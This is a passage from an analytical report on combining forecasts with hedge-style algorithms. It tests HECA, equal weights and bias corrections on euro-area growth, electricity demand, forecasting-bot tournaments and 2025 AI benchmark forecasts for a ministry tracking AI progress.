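Su concludes that HECA should do at least as well as equal weights in the long run, because it does about as well as the best committee, which does at least as well as the committee of all the experts. But the committee of all the experts is sure to match equal weights only in the rounds used to estimate its weights.

For example, suppose two forecasters predict 70 and 60, and past outcomes have led their committee to use weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The committee forecasts 67, and the equal-weight average is 65. If the outcome is 64, the committee's loss is 9 and the average's is 1. If this happened to every committee in every round, HECA could have no regret and still have a higher loss than equal weights each time.

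In Su's results before the pandemic, the best committee barely beat equal weights. From the last quarter of 2016 to the end of 2019, its total squared error was 5.76, compared with 5.77 for the equal-weight average. HECA's was 6.02. Its regret over those 13 quarters was therefore 0.26, which is small but much larger than the best committee's advantage of 0.01 over equal weights.

Adding the exact equal-weight average as a committee closes the gap in Su's argument, because HECA's regret guarantee then applies to equal weights directly. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of committees, so going from five committees to six raises the number of rounds needed only from 33 to 36.

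The ministry can further limit how much worse the combination does than this benchmark by giving the benchmark a larger starting weight. In the proof for squared error, the 1/M came from the best committee's starting weight. If a committee starts with weight p instead, the combination's total loss can exceed that committee's by at most 2B ln(1/p). The bounds for the other committees get looser, since they start with less weight. In the table, five committees share the rest of the starting weight equally.

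| Starting weight on the equal-weight average | Most the combination can ever lose to it in total | Average over five rounds | Rounds until regret against the other committees is below 0.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 3.58B | 0.72B | 36 |
| 0.5 | 1.39B | 0.28B | 47 |
| 0.8 | 0.45B | 0.09B | 65 |
| 0.9 | 0.21B | 0.04B | 79 |

Suppose B is 400 and the equal-weight average has a mean squared error of 100 over five rounds, a typical miss of 10 points. The bound then limits the combination's typical miss to just under 20 points if the average starts with a weight of 1/6, and to less than 12 if it starts with 0.8. The higher starting weight therefore gives the ministry a useful guarantee within five rounds, which none of the bounds against the best committee can do.

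*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination* reports a case in which equal starting weights made the forecasts less accurate overall. Its hedge algorithm combined a forecasting model with a method for correcting the model's errors. On one dataset of exchange rates, the correction used alone increased the mean squared error by 65 percent. The algorithm started with half the weight on the correction and received no outcomes to learn from for the first 96 steps. It later cut the correction's weight to zero, but the combined forecasts still had a mean squared error 5.8 percent higher than the model alone. Starting with weights learned from earlier data removed this increase.

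The ministry has almost no earlier AI forecasts to practice on, so it would have to choose the starting weights by judgment. A high starting weight on the equal-weight average also makes the weights shift more slowly toward the better committees. If B is 400 and the learning rate is 1/800, a committee that starts with a weight of 4 percent and has a squared error 60 lower than everyone else's in each of five rounds would end with 6 percent. Even if all six had started with equal weights, its weight would have risen only from 17 to 23 percent.

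## Results with forecasters whose models were hidden

The guarantees provide little assurance about the first few rounds, so the case for these methods depends on how well they have worked on real forecasts. The closest evidence comes from forecasts of euro-area growth, US growth and electricity demand, and from a tournament for forecasting bots. In all four cases, the combinations relied on past forecasts and outcomes, without information about how the forecasters worked.

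### HECA on euro-area growth

Su tested HECA on the 21 experts from the European Central Bank's survey, using the first 19 quarters for fitting and scoring the remaining 16, from the last quarter of 2016 to the third quarter of 2020. Su's first guess for B was the largest loss any expert had incurred by then. For comparison, Su applied the hedge algorithm directly to the experts, without forming committees, and ran a version of each method that waits for one more outcome before issuing its forecast. The table gives the sums of squared errors.

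| Method | End of 2016 to end of 2019 (13 rounds) | First three quarters of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 5.77 | 299.1 |
| Hedge on the experts | 5.76 | 298.6 |
| HECA | 6.02 | 296.9 |
| Hedge on the experts, waiting | 5.72 | 298.0 |
| HECA, waiting | 5.63 | 292.0 |

Before the pandemic, HECA and equal weights performed almost equally well. HECA had the lower loss in 6 of the 13 quarters, and its total loss was 4 percent higher. In 2020 it had the lower loss in all three quarters, and Su concludes that it outperformed equal weights during the COVID-19 recession.

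In the second quarter of 2020, during the recession, the equal-weight average missed growth by 15.82 percentage points and HECA missed by 15.78. A gap that small would barely change the squared error in a normal quarter, but because both misses were so large, HECA's squared error was 1.48 lower. HECA's total advantage over all 16 rounds was 1.87, so most of it came from that quarter.

The experts had made their forecasts for that quarter in late 2019, so HECA's better result can't have come from predicting the collapse. HECA did better because its forecast was slightly lower than the equally weighted average. If growth had surged by 15 points instead, the same forecast would have done worse than equal weights by about as much.

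Su ran no significance test because the sample was too small for the large-sample approximations that standard tests rely on. The regret theorem guarantees nothing here either, because its bound for 21 committees and 16 rounds would be 1.3 times the largest loss, even if the theorem holds as stated and Su had guessed that loss correctly. Su's guess was based on the years before the pandemic and was far too low, so the bound that applies is weaker still. The data are therefore the only support for the result, and the three rounds that favor HECA most clearly all come from the same shock.

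Most of the small gain came from forming committees. In 2020, applying hedge directly to the experts reduced the loss by 0.4 compared with equal weights, while HECA reduced it by 2.1. Su also tried a different second stage, which updates the weights using each committee's average loss so far. This changed the loss by less than 0.04 in every quarter. The experts' errors were nearly identical, so reweighting could make little difference.

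The versions that wait did better in both periods, but they need outcomes that a user of the survey would get very late. For example, the questionnaire for the third quarter of 2018 asked about growth in the first quarter of 2019. HECA's standard version uses outcomes up to two quarters before the target, so it needed the outcome for the third quarter of 2018, and the flash estimate for that came out only in mid-November. The waiting version also needs the outcome for the following quarter. To forecast the second quarter of 2020, it used the outcome for the first quarter, which the EU's statistics agency published in mid-May, halfway through the quarter being forecast. A ministry that wanted a combined forecast as soon as the survey arrived would have to use older outcomes, and Su didn't test that.

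### Correcting the grid operators' forecasts

The companies that run Europe's electricity grids publish next-day demand forecasts for their zones but not the parameters of the models behind them, so only the companies can retrain those models. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Minkyoung Kim and three co-authors tested whether an outsider could improve these forecasts without the risk of making them much worse.

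The hedge algorithm combined three forecasts. The first was the operator's own, unchanged. The second added a fixed correction, fitted once on early data, and the third added a correction that was updated as new errors came in. The corrections used only past demand and the operator's forecasts. All three forecasts start from the operator's, so this differs from combining four independent forecasters. It is closer to the problem the ministry would have if it suspected that one AI company's forecasts were consistently off and wanted to adjust them.

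Seven of the 36 zones had data complete and plausible enough to use. The table shows the change in mean squared error compared with the operator's forecast, averaged over five runs.

| Zone | Fixed correction alone | Learning correction alone | Hedge combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | −41.1% | −57.5% | −57.3% |
| Germany | −25.1% | −20.5% | −25.0% |
| Italy | −9.8% | +48.2% | −10.1% |
| Portugal | −2.8% | +1.1% | −2.4% |
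| Denmark | +1.0% | +84.9% | −0.5% |
| Croatia | +0.1% | +35.2% | −0.3% |
| Belgium | +0.5% | +20.6% | −0.1% |

The combination reduced the mean error in all seven zones, though in Denmark, Croatia and Belgium the reduction was so small that the main benefit was not making the forecasts worse. Denmark's operator had the most accurate forecast of the seven, and corrections increased the error most there. One correction, which Kim and colleagues tested only on its own, raised it by 102 percent. The combination's largest increase in error in any single run was 0.37 percent, also in Denmark.

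A user couldn't have told from the operators' accuracy alone when to apply a correction. The German and Portuguese forecasts were about equally accurate, yet the learning correction cut the error by a fifth in Germany and slightly increased it in Portugal. The hedge algorithm used the losses to distinguish such cases, giving almost all the weight to the learning correction in Hungary but leaving 64 percent on the operator's forecast in Denmark.

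Equal weights improved the forecasts in only four of the seven zones, because they always gave a third of the weight to a correction that could nearly double the error. So hedge clearly beat equal weights here, unlike in the euro-area test. The pool included a correction that was sometimes very bad, and the algorithm received a new outcome every day to update its weights.

A much simpler correction, adding the mean of the last 200 errors to the operator's forecast, reduced the error by an average of 18.1 percent across the zones, compared with 13.7 percent for the combination. But it raised the error in Denmark by 23.4 percent. When the researchers added this correction to the pool as a fourth member, the average reduction grew to 20.9 percent, but Denmark's error rose by 5.0 percent. The correction had done well there on the practice data used to set the starting weights, so it began with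 60 percent of the weight. The algorithm later removed nearly all of that weight, but only after the forecasts issued before the first outcomes arrived had caused the increase in error.

### Three conditions for using the method

Kim and colleagues give three conditions for using their method, and each comes from an experiment that failed.

First, the members of the pool must change little between issuing a forecast and learning its outcome. When the researchers added a member that updated itself quickly, the combination did worse on one dataset than each of its four members, because the weights reflected the losses of an earlier version of that member. Slowing the member's learning tenfold solved the problem.

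Second, there must be enough rounds to fit the corrections and then adjust the weights. On a series of exchange rates, 303 rounds were enough to fit the learning correction. When the researchers forecast further ahead, only 120 rounds were left for fitting, and the combination's error was 23 percent higher than the original forecast's. With weekly data on flu-like illness, which left 98 to 146 outcomes for adjusting the weights, a plain correction beat the combination in all 50 comparisons. The ministry has far fewer rounds than even the series on which the combination failed, so it couldn't use the learning correction.

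Third, the weights must be set using the same version of the outcomes that the user cares about. Grid operators report a provisional figure for demand within an hour and a settled one up to three months later, after checking the meters. The two differ on average by 0.6 percent in Hungary and 9.4 percent in Italy. The results in the table above all use provisional figures. When the researchers scored the same forecasts against the settled figures, the combination improved the forecasts in only four of the seven zones. In Italy, a 10.1 percent reduction in error became a 6.2 percent increase.

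Changing the weights can't correct for a revision to the outcome, because the revision shifts every forecaster's error by the same amount, and weights that sum to one leave a shared error unchanged. If revisions instead multiplied the outcome by a constant factor, weights that summed to that factor would correct for them, but the hedge algorithm's weights always sum to one.

Learning from the settled figures restored the improvement in all seven zones, even when the figures arrived 30 days late. Italy's error was then 50 percent below the operator's. The researchers couldn't test the full 90-day delay because four years of daily data left too few rounds. They also tried multiplying each forecast by the usual ratio of settled to provisional demand. This reduced Italy's error by 82 percent but raised Denmark's by 66 percent, because the ratio had changed by about three percentage points since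 the period used to calculate it.

AI benchmark results have the same problem when a tester corrects a score or changes the tasks. If the ministry settles its outcomes using the figures available on February 14, it should judge the combination by those figures too. If it cares more about the revised figures, it should wait for them before updating the weights.

### Hedge against simple averaging on US growth

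Ballarin and colleagues found a much larger advantage for hedge than Su did. They had built their models and could inspect them, but they set the combination weights using only the models' losses. They tested 16 pools, one for each pairing of four network designs with four ways of varying the networks. Each pool contained 1,000 neural networks that forecast US growth one quarter ahead, over 48 quarters. The networks in a pool differed in their random starting numbers and, in some pools, also in settings such as how quickly the influence of old data faded.

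Three versions of hedge (constant learning rate, falling learning rate, and AdaHedge) beat the simple average in all 16 pools. AdaHedge's mean squared error was 19 to 42 percent lower than the simple average's. Follow-the-leader beat the simple average in 14 pools. It was the most accurate method in eight pools, and AdaHedge was the most accurate in the other eight.

The table shows one of the most varied pools. The errors are relative to always predicting the average growth rate of the earlier data.

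| Method | Relative mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Median of the networks | 0.97 |
| Simple average | 0.83 |
| Forecast from last quarter's growth alone | 0.76 |
| Hedge, constant rate | 0.63 |
| Hedge, falling rate | 0.60 |
| AdaHedge | 0.48 |
| Follow-the-leader | 0.47 |

The simple average was easy to beat in these pools. In this pool, about a fifth of the networks had a setting that pushed their forecasts close to zero, and the simple average gave them as much weight as the rest. In 12 of the 16 pools, it did worse than a basic model that predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth. The euro-area experts, however, were all about equally accurate, so Su's method could hardly improve accuracy by giving some of them more weight.

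How much the ministry could gain from hedge therefore depends on how much its forecasters differ in skill. Its situation is more like the euro-area survey if all four are competent, but would be more like the case of the neural networks if it used a large pool of automated systems of unknown quality.

### Ten bots or all 274

The forecasting platform Metaculus has tested such a pool. In its summer 2026 tournament, Wilson compared teams of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question against the professionals, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08. Teams of 30 or more bots also did worse than the top ten.

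For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots assigned to the actual outcome to the probability the professionals assigned to it. If the professionals assigned 60 percent, a score of −0.26 means the bots assigned 59.8 percent, and a score of −12.08 means they assigned 53.2 percent. The top ten bots' deficit was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935).

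Metaculus picked the ten bots for the small team using different questions from those used to score them, because using the same questions would have made the team look better than it was. According to its analysis of the spring season, it set aside the 100 questions that the professionals also answered, ranked the bots by their total score on the other 227, and took the top ten. It has used this rule since early 2025, so it presumably did the same in the summer.

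The two sets of questions didn't overlap, but they came from the same months. Metaculus drew the professionals' questions at random from each week's list, so nobody could have known the final ranking while the bots were answering those questions. A user who wanted to rely on the ten best bots would have had to pick them from earlier results. The test shows that the bots' skill carried over from one set of questions to another, but not that it lasted from one season to the next.

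The drop from ten bots to 274 also isn't a test of equal-weight averages in general. Metaculus takes the median of a team's forecasts for yes-or-no questions and averages only the forecasts of numerical quantities. In the spring, the pool also included 65 of Metaculus's own bots, which all used the same prompt with different language models. Many of the forecasts were therefore probably similar, and adding more bots brought in weaker ones without much new information.

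In the spring, the bots answered up to 297 scored questions each, but even with this additional data, none of the top ten was clearly better than the others. Their average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. Teams of two to ten bots performed about equally well, and larger teams did worse. Dropping the weak forecasters and weighting the rest equally seems to have captured most of the benefit available from their track records, much as Diebold and Shin found with the euro-area survey.

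### Rounds, feedback and stability

All of these settings provide more outcomes than AI forecasting does, and most provide them faster.

| Setting | Outcomes available | Wait for an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Euro-area growth | 35 quarters, 16 of them scored | At least six months |
| Electricity demand | One a day for about four years | A day, or up to three months for settled figures |
| US growth | 48 scored quarters | About a quarter |
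| Metaculus, spring 2026 | 297 scored questions | Up to a few months |
| AI Digest's yearly survey | One year, with a second about to end | Most of a year |

The 297 questions aren't fully independent, but they range from elections to gasoline prices, so they provide more separate evidence about skill than five AI benchmarks that resolve on the same day.

The longer the wait for each outcome, the longer a bad forecaster can do harm. Kim and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and divided each loss by the original forecast's average loss. With those settings, a correction that starts with half the weight and raises the mean squared error by 85 percent, as the learning correction did in Denmark, would take about 54 rounds to fall to 1 percent of the weight. That is less than two months with daily outcomes, but 54 years with a yearly survey. The ministry could use a higher learning rate,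 but then a single lucky or unlucky year would move the weights much more.

Past errors are also a better guide in some fields than in others. Kim and colleagues cite a study that found grid operators' errors were strongly related over time in all 16 European countries it covered, which is why a correction based on recent errors could work so well. Skill at forecasting with AI has been much less stable. Against the professionals, Metaculus's bot team scored between −8.9 and −20.0 in the four seasons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, then −1.25 in spring 2026. A ministry that combined the two teams would have learned over four seasons to favor the professionals, but the bots then caught up in less than a year. If the ministry saw only one outcome a year, that whole change could have happened between two updates of the weights.

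## A worked pool of 2025 AI benchmark forecasts, and the error forecasters share

AI Digest's survey for 2025 is the most complete finished round of AI forecasts, so the ministry can use it to try the hedge algorithm on real numbers. One round is enough to show how far the weights would have moved, but not whether reweighting would make AI forecasts more accurate. The survey also includes questions on which every source's forecast was too low, so no average of those forecasts could have been right.

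### Three forecasts of four benchmarks

Four of the survey's five benchmarks are scored as the percentage of problems solved. The example leaves out the fifth, RE-Bench, whose scores can exceed 1. The pool contains three forecasts for each benchmark. The first is the survey's median. The second comes from Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, in which users of the forecasting platform answered the same questions. Between 8 and 15 users had answered each benchmark question by February 2025. The third is a "no change" forecast, which repeats the best score respondents saw when the survey opened. Few people would have defended it, but it lets the ministry see how the algorithm treats a bad forecaster.

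| Benchmark | No change | Survey median | Metaculus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55 | 88 | 89.3 | 80.9 |
| Cybench | 35 | 62 | 70.3 | 82 |
| OSWorld | 24.5 | 60 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2 | 40 | 65.7 | 40.7 |
| Mean squared error | 1,673 | 152 | 209 | |

A typical miss was therefore 12 points for the survey median, 14 for Metaculus and 41 for a forecast of no change. The order is the same in log-odds, where the mean squared errors are 0.42, 0.49 and 5.72.

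Cybench accounts for two thirds of the survey median's loss. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and suggested two reasons for the miss. Some respondents didn't extrapolate from earlier scores, and many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on hacking tasks, because these would attract scrutiny.

Metaculus's FrontierMath forecast, made after OpenAI announced o3, was 25 points too high and accounts for three quarters of its loss. The survey median was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. Epoch AI found that the median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. The later respondents had seen o3 score 24 percent on OpenAI's own test, but the outcome came from Epoch AI's test, on which o3's best score was about 18.7 percent.

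The simple average of all three forecasts has a mean squared error of 289. That is worse than the survey median or Metaculus alone, because a third of the weight goes to the no-change forecast. Averaging only the survey median and Metaculus gives 128, which is better than either alone. So a ministry that wants equal weights as its benchmark still has to decide which forecasts to include.

### One update of the weights

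HECA's first stage uses earlier rounds to choose each committee's members, but this example has no earlier rounds. The ministry would therefore have to treat each forecast as a committee of one, with a starting weight of a third. It would use the mean squared error over the four benchmarks as the loss for a single round. It would then update the weights with a constant learning rate of 1/(2B), where B is the largest loss it allows for, so the new weights would depend heavily on its choice of B.

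| B | Miss that B allows for | No change | Survey median | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 points | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2,500 | 50 points | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 400 | 20 points | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Only the first row's B is safe to choose without hindsight, since a percentage score can't miss by more than 100 points, but with that B the weights barely move. The regret guarantee wouldn't hold for the last row, although it looks the most sensible, because the no-change forecast's loss of 1,673 is far above 400. With B at 2,500, it would take 14 rounds like this one for the no-change forecast to fall below 1 percent of the weight. A hopeless forecaster makes the average worse while it has weight, and it forces the ministry to choose a large B, which slows learning about everyone else. The ministry should leave such a forecaster out from the start.

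The update gives almost no evidence about which of the two serious sources is better. The survey median ends slightly ahead of Metaculus, but only because of FrontierMath. Without that benchmark, the order would reverse, with mean squared errors of 203 for the survey and 70 for Metaculus.

This example is an illustration. All four outcomes arrived together, so feeding the benchmarks to the algorithm one at a time would mean inventing an order to get a nicer-looking sequence of weights. The earliest forecasts on which the ministry could have used the new weights are those for 2026, whose outcomes aren't known yet.

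### When every forecast is too low

On Cybench and OSWorld, all three forecasts were below the outcome. Since an average can't leave the range of its inputs, any weights on the simplex would have given a forecast that was too low. On Cybench, even the best choice, giving Metaculus all the weight, would have missed by 11.7 points. When all the forecasters in a pool make an error in the same direction, the error is called *shared bias*.

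The survey's question about three AI companies' combined revenue is a clearer case, because the forecasts hardly differed. The survey median was $16 billion, and the Metaculus forecast was $16.3 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, reports on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she forecast about $17 billion. The actual revenue was $30.4 billion.

If the ministry had pooled these three forecasts, any weighted average would have been at least $13.4 billion too low. The hedge algorithm would only have moved weight toward Cotra, whose forecast was 44 percent below the outcome. Picking better forecasters wouldn't have helped either, since she was one of the best.

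Weights that sum to one but can be negative could have produced a combined forecast of $30.4 billion. With only Cotra and the survey median in the pool, that would have required a weight of 14.4 on her forecast and −13.4 on the median. A $1 billion rise in the median would then have lowered the combined forecast by $13.4 billion.

The agreement between the sources was also a poor guide to how uncertain the ministry should have been. Their forecasts were within $1 billion of each other, but all missed by more than $13 billion. The ranges that respondents gave were a somewhat better guide. If respondents judge their own uncertainty well, about 80 percent of their 80 percent intervals should contain the outcome. Epoch AI found that the share was between 70 and 87 percent on each of the five benchmarks, but only 58 percent on revenue.

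About half of the revenue error may have come from an outdated starting figure. The survey listed the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but that total used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, the combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given $21.8 billion from the later starting figure. That would have reduced the error by 48 percent on a log scale.

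The same thing happened on Cybench, where Binksmith and colleagues had given respondents a starting score of 35 percent instead of 45. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that to the correct starting score gives a forecast of 72 percent, which would have halved the error. Both calculations assume that respondents reasoned from the number they were given, as many did when explaining their revenue forecasts. They suggest that the ministry could improve its forecasts more by checking the background figures in its questionnaire than by adjusting the weights.

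### How common the error is

Forecasters as a group have underestimated AI progress for several years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups clearly beat educated members of the public. But the institute found that both groups underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error. Both groups also overestimated improvements in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain the result, and a correction learned in one field would have made forecasts worse in the other.

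The institute's LEAP panel then repeated the pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared the panel's forecasts with results up to October 2026. Todd writes about AI and is a member of the panel, so he was also grading his own forecasts.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecast | Already reached |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (median expert) | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
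| FrontierMath (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench Pro result is less dramatic than it looks because the hard set had only 15 problems at the time, as a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out. The median expert expected AI to solve about two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five soon after the survey closed. The best earlier models had each solved one, and three different problems between them. A small problem set can't explain the FrontierMath gap, because that benchmark has several hundred problems.

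The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. As Todd reports, their median answer was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

Even *AI 2027*, which most readers took as an extreme scenario, underestimated revenue. It projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

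This record is less one-sided than it looks. Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, when overestimates couldn't yet be proven wrong. He thinks his own $225 billion revenue forecast may turn out too high. The 2025 forecasts, whose deadline has passed, had more mixed results. The survey median was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did. Some forecasts overshot by much more. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5 percent, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public forecasts, lists a forecast of 75 percent for that year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many academic subjects, but the best score was 37.2 percent.

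### Adding a constant

The simplest remedy for shared bias is to add the pool's average past error to every new forecast, as the regression with a constant does. In hindsight, this would have helped the survey median, whose errors on the four benchmarks were −7.1, 20, 12.6 and 0.7 points, averaging 6.55. Adding 6.55 to each forecast reduces the mean squared error from 152 to 110.

But that calculation uses the outcomes to choose the correction. A fairer check is to estimate the constant from three of the benchmarks, apply it to the fourth, and repeat this for each benchmark. The mean squared error then rises to 195. The SWE-bench Verified forecast worsens most, because it was already 7.1 points too high and the constant estimated from the other three benchmarks adds another 11.1. Adding only half of the estimated constant gives an error of 160, still slightly worse than leaving the forecasts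 unchanged.

If forecasters usually expect too little change, the ministry could instead multiply each predicted gain by a factor above one, which amounts to giving the no-change forecast a negative weight. The best factor in hindsight is 1.17. When the factor is estimated in the fairer way, the mean squared error is 193, about as bad as with the constant.

Estimating a constant from *n* independent errors lowers the expected squared error only if the bias is larger than the errors' standard deviation divided by √*n*. The standard deviation is about 12 points, so the bias would have to exceed about 6 points even if the four errors were independent, which they weren't, because the same models drove progress on all four benchmarks. The measured average is 6.55 points, barely above that threshold.

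The direction of the error can also change from year to year. At the end of 2025, a ministry would have learned to adjust the AI Futures Project's forecasts downward, since progress had been slower than in its *AI 2027* scenario. By April 2026, the project was reporting that AI coding had advanced faster over the previous three to five months than its forecasters had expected. By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Lifland and colleagues calculated that month that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Their calculation measures something different from the earlier grading, but a downward correction learned in 2025 would have been in the wrong direction.

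Cotra's errors also changed direction. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her 2025 forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but by March 2026 her new forecast for METR's time horizon already seemed much too low. A few months later, in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she reconsidered her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She had thought the prediction had clearly failed, but on inspection the case was more ambiguous.

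Corrections of this kind work better where there are many outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of evidence about forecasting bots, reports on *logistic recalibration*, which is roughly the equivalent, for probabilities, of a regression with a constant. It can move all of a forecaster's probabilities up or down, and make them more or less extreme. Applied to two quarters of bots' yes-or-no forecasts, it reduced their average squared error by 0.016. In another study that the review cites, it cut the error from 0.0999 to 0.0934, or about 6.5 percent. The tournaments behind the first result covered general topics, so the ministry can't tell from them whether the correction would work for forecasts of AI progress.

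For now the ministry would do best to start the constant at zero and raise it slowly if the errors stay in the same direction. If a 6-point bias recurs in each of the next five years, it will be worth correcting.

### Adding a trend

The ministry could also add a mechanical extrapolation of past growth to the pool. People's reluctance to predict large changes wouldn't affect it, and it might have raised the pooled forecast on Cybench, where some respondents ignored the trend. But somebody has to choose which trend to extend and on what scale.

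OSWorld shows how much the scale matters. Binksmith and colleagues listed its best score as 12.24 percent in April 2024 and 24.5 percent at the end of that year. The ministry could have assumed that the pace of those eight months would continue for the next twelve.

| What stays constant | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Averaged with the survey median of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per month | 43 | 51 |
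| Gain in log-odds per month | 54 | 57 |
| Percentage growth per month | 69 | 65 |

The outcome was 72.6 percent, so the first two versions would have made the ministry's forecast worse. The third would have improved it, but its projected score would have passed 100 percent about four months later. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, though new benchmarks often have no more than that.

The right scale for revenue is clear, but the trend was still too low. Many respondents assumed that revenue would triple at most. Epoch AI calculated that tripling from the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8 that year, so a forecaster who extrapolated the trend would have shared most of the respondents' bias.

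Time horizons have a longer history, but the forecast still depends heavily on which period is extrapolated. Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's 50 percent horizon had been doubling about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. The longest horizon at the start of 2026 was 4 hours 49 minutes, which would grow to about 16, 19 or 31 hours by the end of the year at those three rates.

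Cotra arrived at her forecast of 24 hours in much this way. The longer trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she went higher because growth might have sped up. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months after the previous leader's release, a gain that would have taken about six months at the fastest of the three rates. METR's estimate was very uncertain, but it doesn't suggest that even the steepest trend was too steep.

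Averaging the candidate trends can still give a bad forecast. Todd says his early forecasts were often halfway between the slower pre-2024 trend and the faster one since, and progress then followed the faster one. Adding a trend to a pool is still useful when the forecasters in it have ignored past data. The ministry should fix the trend's period and scale before it collects the other forecasts, so that it can't pick whichever trend gives the number it likes.

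### Adding people who err the other way

More sources help most when they miss on different sides of the outcome. Suppose the current pool is 10 points too low. Averaging it equally with a new forecast that is 20 points too high would give a forecast only 5 points too high. With equal weights, a forecaster on the opposite side improves the pool as long as its miss is less than three times as large as the pool's. If the forecaster gets only a quarter of the weight, the limit rises to seven times. The ministry can therefore benefit from a source that is clearly less accurate than the ones it already has.

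The number of sources matters much less. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* invited people to answer the same questions on Metaculus and Manifold, so some may have answered in more than one place. Adding Metaculus to the survey median with equal weights would have raised the revenue forecast by $0.15 billion.

Giving more weight to forecasters who expect faster progress than most might offset the shared error, but in 2025 it would have helped a pool on one benchmark and hurt it on another. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project who forecast under their own names finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench, where the survey median was too low. Each did worst on either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than occurred.

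Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were almost the only forecasters who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. A ministry could use this to adjust their claims, for example by treating a six-month forecast as a one-year forecast. But Todd's rule comes from the same 18 months it describes, and nobody has tested it on a later period.

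Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger. Four of its five settled predictions failed, and three of those came from leaders who expected too much: Altman's claim about AI agents, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. However, the site logs the "loudest" predictions, so its sample favors bold ones. It also gives a claim that comes true three months late the same grade as one that never does.

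Either record supports including the leaders, because the ministry needs forecasters who err in the opposite direction from the rest of the pool, and the leaders' error is moderate if Todd is right. But their weight shouldn't be large. In a year like 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, when outsiders' forecasts were already too high, optimistic leaders would have made the pooled forecast worse. A starting weight of 10 or 20 percent would limit the harm in such years and still raise the forecast in years when everyone else is too cautious.

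The harder problem is getting numbers from the companies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines one of the few official company forecasts. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but puts the chance of it coming true at only about 6 percent. It also says the forecast would have been better if Anthropic had been more precise and had said what it expected to see along the way. Without intermediate figures, the ministry can't average the forecast with a panel's forecast of an exam score, or judge the company's accuracy before the date arrives. The ministry could send the companies the same questionnaire as everyone else and ask for a number on each benchmark.

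## What hidden models conceal: common sources, self-interest and unannounced changes

Even if every company filled in the questionnaire, the ministry would see only the numbers. It couldn't tell whether several forecasters had relied on the same source, whether a company had skewed its answer out of self-interest, or whether a vendor was still using the model that produced its track record.

### Several forecasts from one source

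Many AI forecasters start from the same graph, METR's time-horizon trend. The AI Futures Project calls it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, and Cotra and Todd have used it too. The trend became steeper when METR replaced version 1.0 of its measure with version 1.1. Partly for that reason, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. If the new version overstates the pace, both forecasts are wrong in the same direction, as is any other forecast that extends the trend.

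Forecasters also use one another's opinions. The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to the opinions of researchers at AI companies who expect AI to automate AI research soon. If the ministry averages the project's forecast with a company's, it counts the company's opinion twice.

Suppose each forecaster's error has two parts. One comes from the common trend and has a standard deviation of 8 points, and the other is the forecaster's own and has a standard deviation of 6. Each forecaster's total error has a standard deviation of √(64 + 36) = 10 points, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 64/100, or 0.64. Averaging reduces only the forecasters' own part. With four forecasters the combined error has a standard deviation of 8.5 points, and with a hundred it falls only to 8.0.

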